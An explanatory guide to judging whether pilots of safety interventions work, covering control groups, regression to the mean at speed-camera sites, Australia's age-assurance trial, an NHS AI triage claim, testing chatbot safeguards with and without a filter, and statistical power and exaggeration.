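# How to judge whether a pilot of a safety intervention shows that it works

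## What a pilot is and what it can be asked to show

A pilot is a small or time-limited trial of a measure, run before a decision about wider use. A safety intervention is a measure meant to reduce a harm, such as a speed camera, a surgical checklist, or a filter that blocks dangerous answers from a chatbot. A safety intervention that applies to an AI system or its use is usually called a mitigation.

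Pilots often end inconclusively. In *Designing Better Pilot Programs*, a briefing for North Carolina legislators, Nordstrom (2009) concluded that most of the state's pilots had yielded no clear evidence of success or failure, so lawmakers could not tell whether to expand or close them. One common cause was that nobody had decided beforehand what it would mean for the programme to "work".

### The basic terms

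Suppose a company wants to know whether a filter makes its chatbot safer. It picks 2,000 users at random, switches the filter on for 1,000 of them, and tracks both groups for a month. The outcome, meaning what the pilot measures, is the share of users who receive at least one harmful answer. In the group with the filter, 50 users receive one, compared with 80 in the group without it.

The company wants to know how the 1,000 filtered users would have fared in the same month without the filter. This is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people, places or systems without the intervention. Nobody can observe it, so the company estimates it using the other 1,000 users as a control group, a comparable set that does not get the intervention. The effect is the difference between the outcome with the intervention and the counterfactual outcome. The company estimates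 a reduction of 3 percentage points, from 8% to 5%.

A different 2,000 users would have produced slightly different counts, so the estimate needs a margin. A confidence interval, usually given at 95%, is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Here it runs from about 0.8 to 5.2 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a filter that spares anywhere from about 8 to 52 users in every thousand.

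### Two uses of the word

Many methodologists, especially in medicine, would object to calling the company's exercise a pilot. They use the word for a study that tests whether a larger study is feasible, which includes whether people will join and stay, staff can follow the protocol, and the data arrive in usable form. Queen Mary University of London's *Resources for pilot and feasibility studies* gives the example of a trial of closer monitoring for women who notice less fetal movement late in pregnancy. The researchers recorded recruitment, retention, acceptability and adherence to the protocol, along with how often births went badly.

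The same guide firmly advises against using a pilot to assess effectiveness, because a pilot by definition has too few participants to do so. A typical British pilot trial aims for about 30 participants in each group. An effect estimated from so few people is imprecise and may well be too large. Researchers who plan the main study around that estimate can then make the main study too small.

Governments use the word "pilot" for something more ambitious. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, recommended that closely monitored pilots come before the full-scale introduction of new policies wherever possible. It adopted an earlier government report's distinction between impact pilots, which measure a policy's likely effects against a counterfactual, and process pilots, which explore how best to deliver it. Many pilots attempt both, and Jowell wanted the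 purpose stated in advance so that the methods and timetable could fit it.

The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but it matters because of what comes next. After a medical pilot there should be a definitive trial. After a government pilot there is often a national policy, and nobody runs the definitive trial. If officials read a feasibility study as though it were an impact pilot, the question of effectiveness goes unasked at the only moment when the answer could have changed the decision. (Some pilots also serve political purposes that have little to do with evidence.)

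### Four things "it works" can mean

The sentence "the pilot showed that it works" can carry at least four claims. A hospital checklist illustrates them.

| Claim | For a hospital checklist | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: the measure can be carried out | Staff complete the checklist at nearly every operation | Records of delivery, such as take-up, errors, complaints and running costs |
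| Effect in the pilot: the measure changed the measured outcome | The pilot wards had fewer complications than they would have had otherwise | A control group or another sound estimate of the counterfactual, with enough cases for a usefully narrow confidence interval |
| Effect elsewhere: it would do the same in other places | Other hospitals would see a similar fall | Trials in varied settings, or good knowledge of the local conditions behind the result |
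| Worth: it reduces the harm of concern by enough to justify its cost | Fewer patients die or suffer lasting injury, at an acceptable price | A measure of the harm itself or a well-tested substitute, plus side effects and the cost at full scale |

One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. Staff may fill in every checklist without reducing complications, and Nordstrom warns that even exceptionally well-run programmes may make no discernible difference to the problem. An intervention that works may also cost too much to expand. In Nordstrom's example, a pilot delivers a new service to four schools for $1 million, but extending it across the state to roughly 2,400 schools would cost $600 million.

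Feasibility is the easiest of the four to establish, because it mostly requires counting what happened. The other three require a comparison with something that did not happen or has not happened yet. This is one reason pilots often produce good evidence of feasibility and their sponsors are tempted to treat it as evidence of the other three.

Methodologists have a parallel vocabulary for the ways in which a causal claim can fail. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, took over four kinds of validity from the social scientists Shadish, Cook and Campbell and applied them to trials that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others:

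- Construct validity is the degree to which the outcome measure captures the thing of interest, such as coding competence, and not merely something easy to score, such as speed.
- Internal validity concerns whether access to the AI system caused the difference between the groups, or whether something else did, for instance a model update halfway through or people in the control group quietly using a chatbot of their own.
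- External validity concerns the people, tasks and settings to which the finding extends.
- Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the numbers are sufficient for the claim and whether the researchers have interpreted them properly.

Internal and statistical conclusion validity concern the intervention's effect in the pilot, while external validity concerns its effect elsewhere. Weak construct validity most undermines the claim that the intervention is worthwhile, because an intervention can improve a score without reducing the harm.

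### What a pilot of an AI mitigation looks like

The guidelines by Kelly and colleagues cover only trials with human participants, not benchmarks, which score a model's outputs against a fixed set of tests. Developers pilot mitigations through both trials and benchmarks, and also by releasing them in stages.

The easiest method is to run a test suite with and without the mitigation. A developer sends the same thousand harmful requests to the chatbot twice, once with the filter on and once with it off, and counts the harmful answers. Someone evaluating a speed camera can't make this comparison, because they can't rerun the same year on the road without the camera. The test can therefore give very good evidence of the filter's effect on those thousand requests. But testers wrote the requests, and a fixed list leaves out the rephrasing that a determined person would try after a refusal.

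A trial with users, like the company's month-long experiment, includes those people. It takes longer, and it leaves the control group without the protection. It is also poorly suited to measuring rare harms. If one user in a million would do something catastrophic with the chatbot's help, a trial of 2,000 will almost certainly include no such user.

In a staged release, the developer gives the mitigation to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and looks for faults at each step. Jowell describes a similar phased introduction of policies, in which a government starts with a limited number of areas, ideally picked at random. If the developer also picks the first 1% at random, the remaining users form a control group. If the first users volunteered, they may differ from everyone else in ways that affect the outcome, and the release is then mainly a test of feasibility.

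### Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial

In December 2024 Australia enacted a law that requires certain social media platforms, from 10 December 2025, to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. To comply, platforms must be able to tell who is under 16, and the government had commissioned a trial of tools for doing this. The results, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), came out in August 2025, after the law had passed but before the requirement took effect.

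The trial covered 48 providers. Some of their products check a date of birth against documents or records, some estimate age from a face, and some infer it from data a service already has about the user. Between 1,250 and 1,300 people took part in school trials across five states and territories, and "mystery shoppers" went through the checks as ordinary customers would. For the products that verify a date of birth, the evaluators ran 11,934 tests and reported an average accuracy of 97.05% among the mystery shoppers.

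This is evidence of feasibility. The Age Check Certification Scheme aimed to determine whether the technologies were "technically feasible and operationally deployable", and left politicians to decide whether to deploy them. Its criteria included accuracy, reliability, ease of use, bias, privacy and resistance to spoofing. No criterion covered what children encounter online or how they fare, and the evaluators did not compare children behind age checks with children who faced none. The trial was not designed to test the other three claims and supports none of them.

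The first headline finding was nonetheless that age assurance can be done "privately, efficiently and effectively". In *Albanese Government releases age assurance technology trial findings*, the press release that accompanied the report, the Australian Government said the trial had found the technology "effective in protecting young Australians from explicit and age-inappropriate content online". That is a claim about harm, which the trial did not measure.

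eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, published its first evaluation of the law itself, *Early days, early insights*, in 2026. It surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, but eSafety had not expected any so soon and considered it too early to judge the policy's outcomes.

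The most common reason children gave for still having accounts, at 50.2%, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Only 18.2% said that a platform had checked and got their age wrong. The trial had tested how age-check tools perform when children use them, but it could not test how often platforms would ask children to use them, which turned out to be the larger problem.

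Platforms could also use a good tool badly. According to Head Topics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year*, a news report from December 2026, the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, had complained in March that platforms let under-age users repeat age checks until they passed. If a tool wrongly passes 3% of under-age attempts and each attempt is independent, a child with ten attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Real errors are probably not independent, since the same face is likely to get a similar result each time, but the accuracy of one check is still a poor guide to the accuracy of a system that allows many.

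eSafety's before-and-after figures have no control group. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, tried to supply one by using adolescents just over 16, whom the law does not cover. Among their 408 participants, daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% for those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% for those over 16. If the older group is a fair stand-in for the younger, that is a large effect. But when the researchers concentrated on adolescents close to their sixteenth birthday, where the two groups should be most alike, they found no clear jump in use at the age limit. They had planned the study to detect a very big one, with daily use of 90% on one side of the line and 45% on the other, so a moderate effect could have escaped them.

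Both studies describe a law that platforms were barely applying. In March 2026 eSafety announced a move towards enforcement, and its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* listed failures that included weak measures against new under-age accounts. By December Meta had removed 1.5 million accounts from Instagram and Facebook, half of them since July, and eSafety's investigations of Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were still open. eSafety plans to keep surveying the children until late 2027. Platforms may be applying the law more fully by the time of the later surveys, but it took effect across the whole country on a single day, leaving no Australian under-16s outside it to serve as a control group.

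## Finding out what would have happened without the intervention

Evaluators of Australia's age limit had no control group, so they tried to estimate what would have happened without it from past data or from slightly older teenagers. A pilot usually gives evaluators more options, because some people or places go without the measure while it runs. These make a good control group if they were chosen at random. If they instead went without the measure because they had less of a problem to begin with or did not want it, their results might have differed from the pilot group's even if nobody had received it.

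### Five comparisons, from weakest to strongest

A rival explanation is anything other than the intervention that could have produced the same change in the outcome. Collisions on a road may fall after a speed camera goes up because cars have become safer, because a new bypass has drawn traffic away, or because the road had, by chance, an unusually high number of collisions in the preceding few years. Statisticians call this last effect regression to the mean. After an unusually bad figure, the next one tends to be closer to the average, even without any intervention.

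| Comparison | Rival explanations it removes | Rival explanations it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, in the same places | Lasting differences between places | Trends, other changes at the same time, regression to the mean |
| Before and after, with controls | Trends and events that affect both groups alike | Events that affect only one group; regression to the mean, if only the treated places had unusually bad figures |
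| Matched sites, with controls that resemble the treated places, including in their past record | Differences in whatever the evaluators matched on; much of the regression to the mean | Differences nobody measured, such as better management |
| Staggered introduction, with the places still waiting as controls | Events that affect all places alike; selection too, if chance sets the order | Selection and regression to the mean, if the worst places go first; effects that leak into the waiting places |
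| Randomisation, in which chance decides who gets the measure | Systematic differences between the groups at the start, measured or not; regression to the mean | Bad luck in the draw, unequal dropout, leakage, controls who find the measure elsewhere |

Controls can change an estimate considerably. Suppose collisions fall from 200 to 120 at sites with new cameras and from 500 to 400 at comparable sites without them. Without the cameras, collisions at the camera sites would presumably also have fallen by 20%, to 160. The estimated effect of the cameras is therefore the fall from 160 to 120, or 25%, whereas a before-and-after comparison gives 40%.

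Evaluators without a control group can use an interrupted time series, which is better than comparing one figure from before the intervention with one from after. They measure the outcome many times before and after the intervention starts and check whether it departs from its earlier trend. The trial registry ISRCTN lists a study that includes such an analysis of how quickly GP practices complete urgent online consultations before and after they introduce an AI triage tool. This method accounts for a steady trend that was already under way, but it can't separate the tool's effect from that of another change made at the same time, such as a practice hiring two receptionists that month.

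Matching sites by their past collision counts can also bias the comparison. Suppose a dangerous road had ten collisions before it got a camera, and the evaluators match it with a normally safer road that also had ten. Chance probably raised the safer road's count more, so that count will fall further in the next period, and the camera will look less effective than it is.

With randomisation, evaluators don't have to think of every rival explanation. Dangerous roads, keen managers and unlucky years are spread roughly equally across both groups, and both groups regress to the mean to a similar degree. Kelly and colleagues treat random assignment as the standard for trials of access to AI, and advise researchers who can't use it to choose the strongest alternative and discuss its assumptions openly. Random assignment is the stronger design only if the trial is run well. A trial that loses half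 its participants can easily mislead more than a careful comparison of matched sites.

### Regression to the mean and speed cameras

Road authorities usually put speed cameras where collisions have recently been frequent. Some of these places are persistently dangerous, but others have had more collisions than usual by chance, and their collision numbers would generally fall even without a camera.

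Among 1,000 identical stretches of road that average four collisions every three years, with purely random variation, about 51 would have eight or more in any three-year period. Those 51 would average 8.7 collisions in that period and four in the next, a fall of 54%. An authority that had put cameras on those 51 between the two periods could report that collisions had more than halved, even if the cameras had done nothing.

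Real roads differ in how dangerous they are, so part of a high count reflects real danger and will persist. The statistician Mike Maher worked on the question for the British government's 2005 evaluation of its national camera programme. At a subset of sites, fatal and serious collisions had apparently fallen by 50%. Maher (2013) told the Scottish government in *Statistical Advice* that the fall was 19% after correcting for regression to the mean.

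Maher also gives a breakdown from the same evaluation, which is consistent with this because its figures are shares of the original count. Of an overall fall of 54%, he attributes 10 percentage points to the general trend, 34 to regression to the mean and 10 to the cameras. For every 100 collisions in the baseline period, the trend removes 10 and regression another 34, so 56 would have happened later without cameras. With cameras there were 46, a fall of 18%. An evaluator who allowed for the trend but overlooked regression would expect 90 collisions and credit the cameras with a fall of 49%.

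The correction is based on little data. Maher (2015), in *If we want safer roads, we need higher standards*, called the subset small and not necessarily representative.

A delay between choosing the sites and treating them can avoid the problem. Collisions during the delay don't affect which sites are chosen, so they make a fair baseline. Maher cites an analysis of 906 sites with a delay of at least six months before a road-safety measure. Collisions fell by 43% compared with the period used to select the sites, but by 23% compared with the delay period.

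Correcting for trend alone is not enough. Maher counted 743 fatal and serious collisions at 288 Scottish camera sites during three-year baseline periods, and 726 during later periods that averaged seven and a half years. Based on national trends, he would have expected about 1,359 in the later periods, so the actual count was 47% lower than expected. He warned that this estimate still relied on assuming no regression to the mean, and that the baselines did not justify that assumption.

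### The empirical Bayes correction

Evaluators often can't delay installation because the cameras are already in place. The standard alternative is the empirical Bayes method, which estimates a site's underlying rate by combining its own record with those of similar sites.

The method needs the site's observed count, the average for similar sites, and a shape parameter. The average comes from a statistical model that researchers fit to other roads using traffic, length and junctions. The shape parameter comes from the same model and is higher when the true rates of similar sites cluster more closely around that average.

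> expected count = (shape parameter + observed count) ÷ (shape parameter ÷ average for similar sites + 1)

Suppose similar sites average 4 collisions, this site had 10, and the shape parameter is 4. The expected count is (4 + 10) ÷ (4/4 + 1) = 7, halfway between the site's own record and the average. If the site then has 5 collisions in an equally long period with a camera, the estimated reduction is from 7 to 5, or 29%. Without the correction, the estimate would be a reduction from 10 to 5, or 50%. If collisions were also falling by 10% across the country, the expected count would drop to 6.3 and the estimated reduction to 21%.

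The corrected result depends heavily on the shape parameter. With a value of 1, sites of the same type differ widely, so the high count mostly reflects a high underlying rate, and the estimated fall from the same data is 43%. With a value of 20, the sites are nearly alike, the expected count is 5, and the camera appears to have had no effect. Readers of a corrected result should therefore ask where the model came from and whether its sites resemble the ones in the pilot. In the British model the parameter was 1.92. For one rural site with 8 collisions and a prediction of 6.12, Maher calculated an expected count of 7.55. The correction was modest because the site's record was not extreme.

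The correction can also be too large. If engineers chose a site partly because they knew about a blind bend, and the model doesn't account for bends, the site is more dangerous than the formula implies. Some of the camera's real effect will then be mistaken for regression to the mean.

Researchers in Norway applied the method to 223 fixed cameras installed between 2000 and 2010, and also controlled for trends, traffic volumes and changes in speed limits. They reported in *Safety effects of fixed speed cameras* (2015) that injury crashes fell by 22% on the stretch from 100 metres before the camera to one kilometre after it. They found no statistically significant change overall in the number of people killed or severely injured, but did find one for cameras installed from 2004 onwards.

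This is close to the British result, and to the falls of 15% in collisions with injuries and 25% in fatal and serious ones that Maher found when he modelled ten British camera partnerships without the empirical Bayes formula. His simpler method leaves out the period that led to each site's selection and compares collisions before that period with collisions after the camera was installed. Its weakness is that the start of the selection period is rarely recorded. In London, the transport authority had announced that deaths and serious injuries at camera sites fell by 58%, but they fell by the same percentage across the whole city. When Maher analysed the London data, he had to go back five years to clear the selection period, and he then found no significant effect of the cameras.

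Cameras therefore probably prevent about a fifth of collisions at a typical site, though the effect varies between areas. Anyone who responds to a bad spell risks the same mistake, whether they retrain a hospital ward after a cluster of infections or add a filter to a chatbot after a week of alarming headlines.

### The claim that AI triage cut phone queues by 29%

In July 2026 NHS England announced a national rollout of an AI triage tool that asks patients about their symptoms and directs them to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care advice. One aim is for patients who most need a GP to see one sooner. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, an initial trial at a practice in Sussex had cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%, "helping to end the 8am rush while maintaining patient satisfaction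 levels". The practice has 23,000 patients and four sites. According to LBC's *AI triage tool unveiled as part of NHS app*, the health secretary, James Murray, soon told an interviewer that the pilot had reduced the volume of calls in the 8am rush by about a third.

The announcement gave no source for the figure. *Miracles happen*, an article in the medical evidence newsletter Trust the Evidence, reported that a search for one had found no public evaluation. A later article, *The Miracle Statistic Revisited*, reported finding a preprint about the Sussex pilot that covered patient satisfaction, interviews and how often the tool agreed with GPs, but contained no analysis of phone queues.

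NHS England's press office eventually explained that the 29% came from an internal evaluation. According to the explanation, quoted in Trust the Evidence's *Statistics, claims and AI*, staff used data from the practice's phone system to compare monthly averages for December 2024 to April 2025, before AI triage, with those for December 2025 to April 2026, after it. This before-and-after comparison at one practice used the same months in both years, which removes the effect of the season but not the other possible explanations for the change.

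After a complaint to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, NHS England released supporting data on 4 September. Calls entering the queue had indeed fallen substantially. The writers then set out seven objections in Trust the Evidence's *TTE seeks further regulatory review of NHS England’s AI announcement*, and the regulator upheld the substance of their second complaint, as they later reported in Trust the Evidence's *The 29% AI miracle statistic*. Several of the objections bear on the comparison:

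- The practice had made several changes to its service over the period, so the data can't isolate the triage tool.
- An AI system for managing calls was apparently already running before the baseline months. The regulator asked NHS England to clarify which intervention the figure was meant to measure.
- Something had changed in how calls reached the queue. If a new phone menu sends 200 of every 1,000 callers elsewhere, the queue receives 20% fewer calls even if just as many people ring.
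- The data counted calls, while the announcement referred to people. One patient who redials four times is four calls.

The released calculation, adjusted for working days, also gave about 27.5% rather than 29%, but this matters much less than the missing control group. The design supports the claim that roughly 28% fewer calls entered this practice's queue than a year earlier, but not that AI triage caused the fall. Monthly totals also don't show how many calls came in at 8am.

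There are some data for a better comparison. The blogger amcunningham72 used NHS records of incoming calls and online requests for about 4,300 practices in February 2026 in *Digital Triage in General Practice*. An evaluator with such records from before and after the tool was adopted could check how calls changed at similar practices that did not adopt it.

The blogger compared practices that relied heavily on online request forms, which staff then triage, with practices that used them little. The heavy-use practices received 25% of the day's calls between 8am and 10am, compared with 35% at the light-use practices. But they handled 40% more answered calls and online requests combined in those two hours, and fewer of their patients reported a good experience. The practices chose how much to use the forms, and the blogger acknowledges that unmeasured differences between them may explain the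 results. The findings concern online forms in general, not the Sussex tool, but they suggest that a practice can shorten its phone queue while more work arrives by another route.

### Testing an AI model with and without the mitigation

For AI systems, a common mistake is to compare a new model that has a safeguard with an old model that lacks it. Suppose the old chatbot gave harmful answers to 8% of test requests, and the new one, with a filter, gives them to 5%. Without the filter, the new model might also have given harmful answers to 5%, which would mean the filter does nothing, or to 12%, which would mean it prevents more than half of them. Researchers can find out only by testing the new model with the filter off. For the same reason, Kelly and colleagues tell researchers to pin the model version, which means using the same version throughout a study.

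*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety reports of leading developers in early 2025 and found that most gave results only for models without safeguards or only for models with them. OpenAI had reported both for its model o1, whereas Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. If a report gives results only with safeguards, a reader can't tell whether the model is safe because the safeguards work or because it lacks the knowledge to cause harm. In the second case, the next, more capable model may not be safe.

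They illustrated the point with four models of the time. They lacked access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge by asking chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it had answered only 45% of the questions correctly, so it would have been less worrying if it had complied more often. Because this compares different models, it can't show how much any one safeguard contributed. Measuring that would require testing the same model with the safeguard on and off.

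"Without the intervention" can mean without the safeguard being tested or without any safeguards at all. To decide whether to add a filter, a developer should compare the current product with the same product plus the filter, because existing safeguards may already block most of what the filter would catch. To judge how much harm the model could do if someone stole it or got round its defences, the developer needs to test a version with every safeguard removed. A filter may add almost nothing to the current product even if the full set of safeguards makes a very large difference.

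### Randomising users or conversations

Unlike a test request, a real user can't be in both conditions at once, so a developer who wants to include users has to assign the filter at random, either to users or to individual conversations. Assigning it by conversation gives more precise estimates because there are far more conversations than users, but a user's experience in one conversation can affect what they do in the next.

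Suppose the filter blocks 60% of harmful requests, the unfiltered chatbot answers all of them, and every blocked user tries once more in a new conversation. If the developer randomises by conversation, 40% of harmful requests succeed with the filter and 100% without it, so the filter appears to reduce harmful answers by 60%. If the developer randomises by user, blocked users face the filter again when they retry. Out of 100 users in the filtered group who make a harmful request, 40 succeed at first and another 24 on the retry, assuming the attempts are independent. The filter therefore reduces the number of users who get a harmful answer by 36%. This second figure is a better guide to the effect of a full release, because every conversation will then have the filter.

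Spillover is the effect of a measure on people who did not receive it. It can happen between users, for example when colleagues share an account or answers. Kelly and colleagues recommend randomising at the level where effects spread, which here means assigning whole workplaces or classes together. This leaves fewer independent units, so the trial needs more users for the same precision.

People in the control group may also obtain the intervention on their own. In a trial of an AI tool that checks prescriptions for errors, for example, 20% of the doctors in the control group might quietly use a similar tool. Dropping those doctors from the analysis would undo the randomisation, because they probably differ from their colleagues. Kelly and colleagues advise evaluators to log what people actually use and to first analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. This intention-to-treat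 analysis estimates the effect of offering the tool.

Evaluators can then estimate the effect of using the tool. If doctors who are offered it make 4 fewer errors per 100 prescriptions than the controls, and all of them use it compared with 20% of the controls, the estimated effect of use is 4 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 5 fewer errors per 100 prescriptions. This assumes that the offer affects errors only through use of the tool, that the tool the controls use works equally well, and that the offer doesn't discourage anyone from using one.

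When a chatbot filter blocks a request, the user may take that request to another company's chatbot, and the developer's logs will not include the answer they get there. The trial can still estimate the filter's effect on the developer's own product, but the overall reduction in harm may be smaller.

### The dispute over randomised trials

Nicole Marwell and Jennifer Mosley, who study social policy at the University of Chicago, think funders have come to rely too much on randomised trials. The University of Chicago's *Are randomized controlled trials harming nonprofits?* summarises their 2025 book on the subject. A programme against youth gun violence might need many hundreds of participants to show an effect, and the neighbourhood may not have that many eligible young people. Members of the control group often find similar help elsewhere. A charity can't change its programme during a trial,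 even when it notices a problem. If the trial finds no effect, either the programme or the trial may have failed. Marwell and Mosley also worry that charities will drift towards work with easily measured results. They want charities to survey participants more often and improve their programmes through quick, small experiments.

Ettelt and Mays (2015), in *Advice on commissioning external academic evaluations of policy pilots*, reach a similar view from their experience with health and social care in England. They advise against a trial unless the government is genuinely uncertain whether the policy works, and they say such uncertainty is rare in national pilots. They also want the intervention to be well defined, stable, and wide enough in reach to produce a measurable effect. They consider a randomised trial the wrong design for a pilot that exists mainly to help local managers put a settled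 policy into practice.

In many cases these are good reasons not to run a trial, but they are much weaker reasons to accept other evidence that a programme works. Small numbers and controls who get help elsewhere also weaken a matched comparison, and a survey of participants has no control group at all. If a programme changes every month, no design can measure its effect, because there is no single programme to measure, but its managers can still learn and report a lot about delivery. A minister who has already decided on a policy can reasonably pilot its delivery, but shouldn't then cite the pilot as proof that the policy works.

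There is also an ethical objection to control groups. Linda Mountain, who worked on the British camera analysis, explained in *Speed cameras do reduce accidents, say researchers* (2008) that evaluators had avoided them because leaving dangerous sites without any safety measure could lead to deaths. This objection is strong when an authority can treat every site and has good reason to expect a benefit, but weaker when there are cameras for only half the sites, since some will go without anyway. Choosing sites at random is still worse than treating the most dangerous ones if the authority knows which those are, but recent collision counts are a less reliable guide to that than they seem.

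Some of the practical objections to randomised trials are weaker for digital tools, because software can assign thousands of users at random for almost nothing and record what each of them did. Trials in clinics are harder, but the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes one with more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinicians made better decisions with the AI tool, but patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly. BMJ Group's editorial *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence* points out that new medicines normally need evidence from randomised trials before widespread use, and argues that spending on the scale of the NHS rollout should also be based on evidence.

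NHS England expects its triage tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year of the announcement and every user of the NHS App by April 2028. Because it has already decided to expand the tool's use, Ettelt and Mays would probably advise against a full trial. But the rollout will take time, and if NHS England randomly chose the order in which practices receive the tool, the practices still waiting would provide the control group that the Sussex pilot lacked.

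## Checking whether the pilot was large enough

Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but in any one pilot chance still leaves some difference between them. One group may include more careless drivers, or more users who ask for dangerous information. Sampling error is the resulting gap between the estimated effect and the true effect. It shrinks as the pilot grows, but halving it takes four times as many participants.

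### Standard error and power

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. In the chatbot company's experiment, with 1,000 users in each group, the estimated reduction of 3 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives the range of 0.8 to 5.2 points. Researchers call a result statistically significant when the interval excludes zero, which happens when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

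Power is the chance that a study of a given size detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, where "detects" usually means "gives a significant result". If the filter's true effect is 3 points, the company's experiment had a power of about 78%, close to the 80% that researchers usually aim for. With 100 users in each group, the standard error would have been about 3.5 points and the power about 14%. Such a pilot would most likely have found no significant effect, even though a filter with that effect would spare more than a third of the users who would otherwise receive a harmful answer.

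A study reaches 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 times the standard error. Planners therefore have to assume an effect before they can choose a sample size, and they tend to be optimistic. *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* reports that the assumed effect was larger than the observed effect in 82% of the trials it covered. A pilot with a stated power of 80% may have had far less power to detect the measure's real effect, so it helps to ask what effect the planners assumed and where they got it.

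### Why small pilots exaggerate when they succeed

Low power obviously makes a pilot likely to miss a real effect. It also makes the pilot's successes misleading, which is less obvious.

Suppose a course for new drivers raises their scores on a hazard test by 0.2 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how much scores vary between drivers. The pilot has 64 drivers, half of whom take the course.

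> standard error = √(1/32 + 1/32) = 0.25 standard deviations

To be significant, the estimate must be at least 1.96 × 0.25 = 0.49 standard deviations from zero. That is almost two and a half times the true effect, so a pilot that estimates the effect correctly will not produce a significant result. About 13% of such pilots will reach significance, and their estimates will average about 0.61, or three times the true effect. Around 2% of the significant results will have the wrong sign, as if the course made drivers worse. For 80% power, the pilot would need about 390 people in each group.

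Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the exaggeration ratio as the average factor by which statistically significant results overstate the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 when power is 80%, but it becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. They recommend calculating it, even after a study has ended, using a plausible effect taken from other research. The study's own estimate is unsuitable because it may itself be exaggerated.

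A big sample doesn't guarantee high power. Gelman and Carlin re-examined a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents had a daughter as their first child, compared with 48% of everyone else, a statistically significant difference. Other research on the sex ratio at birth has mostly found differences of around one percentage point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from this survey would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction, and it would overstate the size of the difference about eightfold on average.

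Researchers can sometimes raise power without recruiting more participants. *Dyslexia treatment studies* calculates power and the exaggeration ratio for a trial with 20 participants per group, the median in an earlier review. If the researchers compare only reading scores after treatment, power is 13% and the exaggeration ratio is 3.01. If they also adjust for each participant's score before treatment, power rises to 28% and the ratio falls to 1.83. Both figures are still poor, but the improvement requires only a reading test before treatment.

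Power as low as this is common in medicine. In *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) analysed 23,551 trials and estimated that the median trial had 13% power to detect the treatment's actual effect, and that only 12% of trials reached 80%. They also examined modestly significant results, with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.) Half of these results overstated the effect by at least 56%, and a quarter by at least 181%. An identical repeat of the trial would reach significance in the same direction only 37% of the time. But 95% of the results had the direction right, so a small trial with a significant result is usually better evidence that a treatment helps than of how much it helps.

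Looking at the lower end of the confidence interval would prevent many overstatements, but selecting the significant results distorts the intervals too. Some philosophers of statistics think the worry about exaggeration is misdirected. The blog post *a statistically significant result indicates h when powh is low* (2022) argues that the exaggeration comes from taking the best estimate at face value instead of looking at the lower end of the interval. In the driving example, an estimate of 0.61 has an interval from 0.12 to 1.10, which includes the true effect of 0.2. But only about 78% of the driving pilots that reach significance have a 95% interval that contains the true effect.

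The exaggeration ratio is also more useful as a warning than as a correction, because calculating it requires assuming the true effect, which is what the pilot is meant to estimate. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, points out that Gelman has described such calculations as having rhetorical value and would not use them in practice.

### Nudges in journals and nudges in government

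The exaggeration matters most when people see only the successes. If an agency runs twenty small pilots and announces only the three with statistically significant results, nearly everyone who hears about them will overestimate how well the measures work.

Something like this appears to have happened with nudges. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice, for example through a reminder letter or a simpler form, without forbidding anything or significantly changing the financial incentives. Many governments have nudge units that design and test them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials from academic journals with 126 trials by two of the largest units in the United States. The average nudge raised take-up, such as the share of people who get a vaccine, by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the units' trials.

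In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reported that the median group receiving a nudge had 484 people in the journal trials and 10,006 in the units' trials. The median journal trial could detect an effect of 6.3 percentage points with 80% power, compared with 0.8 points for the units. If the true effect of a nudge were 1.4 points, the median journal trial would have only about a 10% chance of reaching significance, and its estimate would have to be at least 4.4 points to do so.

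Small trials alone would not have produced the gap, because their overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out if every trial were public. The units kept records of all their trials, but the working paper estimated that researchers publish only about a tenth of the trials that find nothing significant. Correcting for this lowered the average effect in the journals from 8.7 points to 3.2, with a standard error of 1.9.

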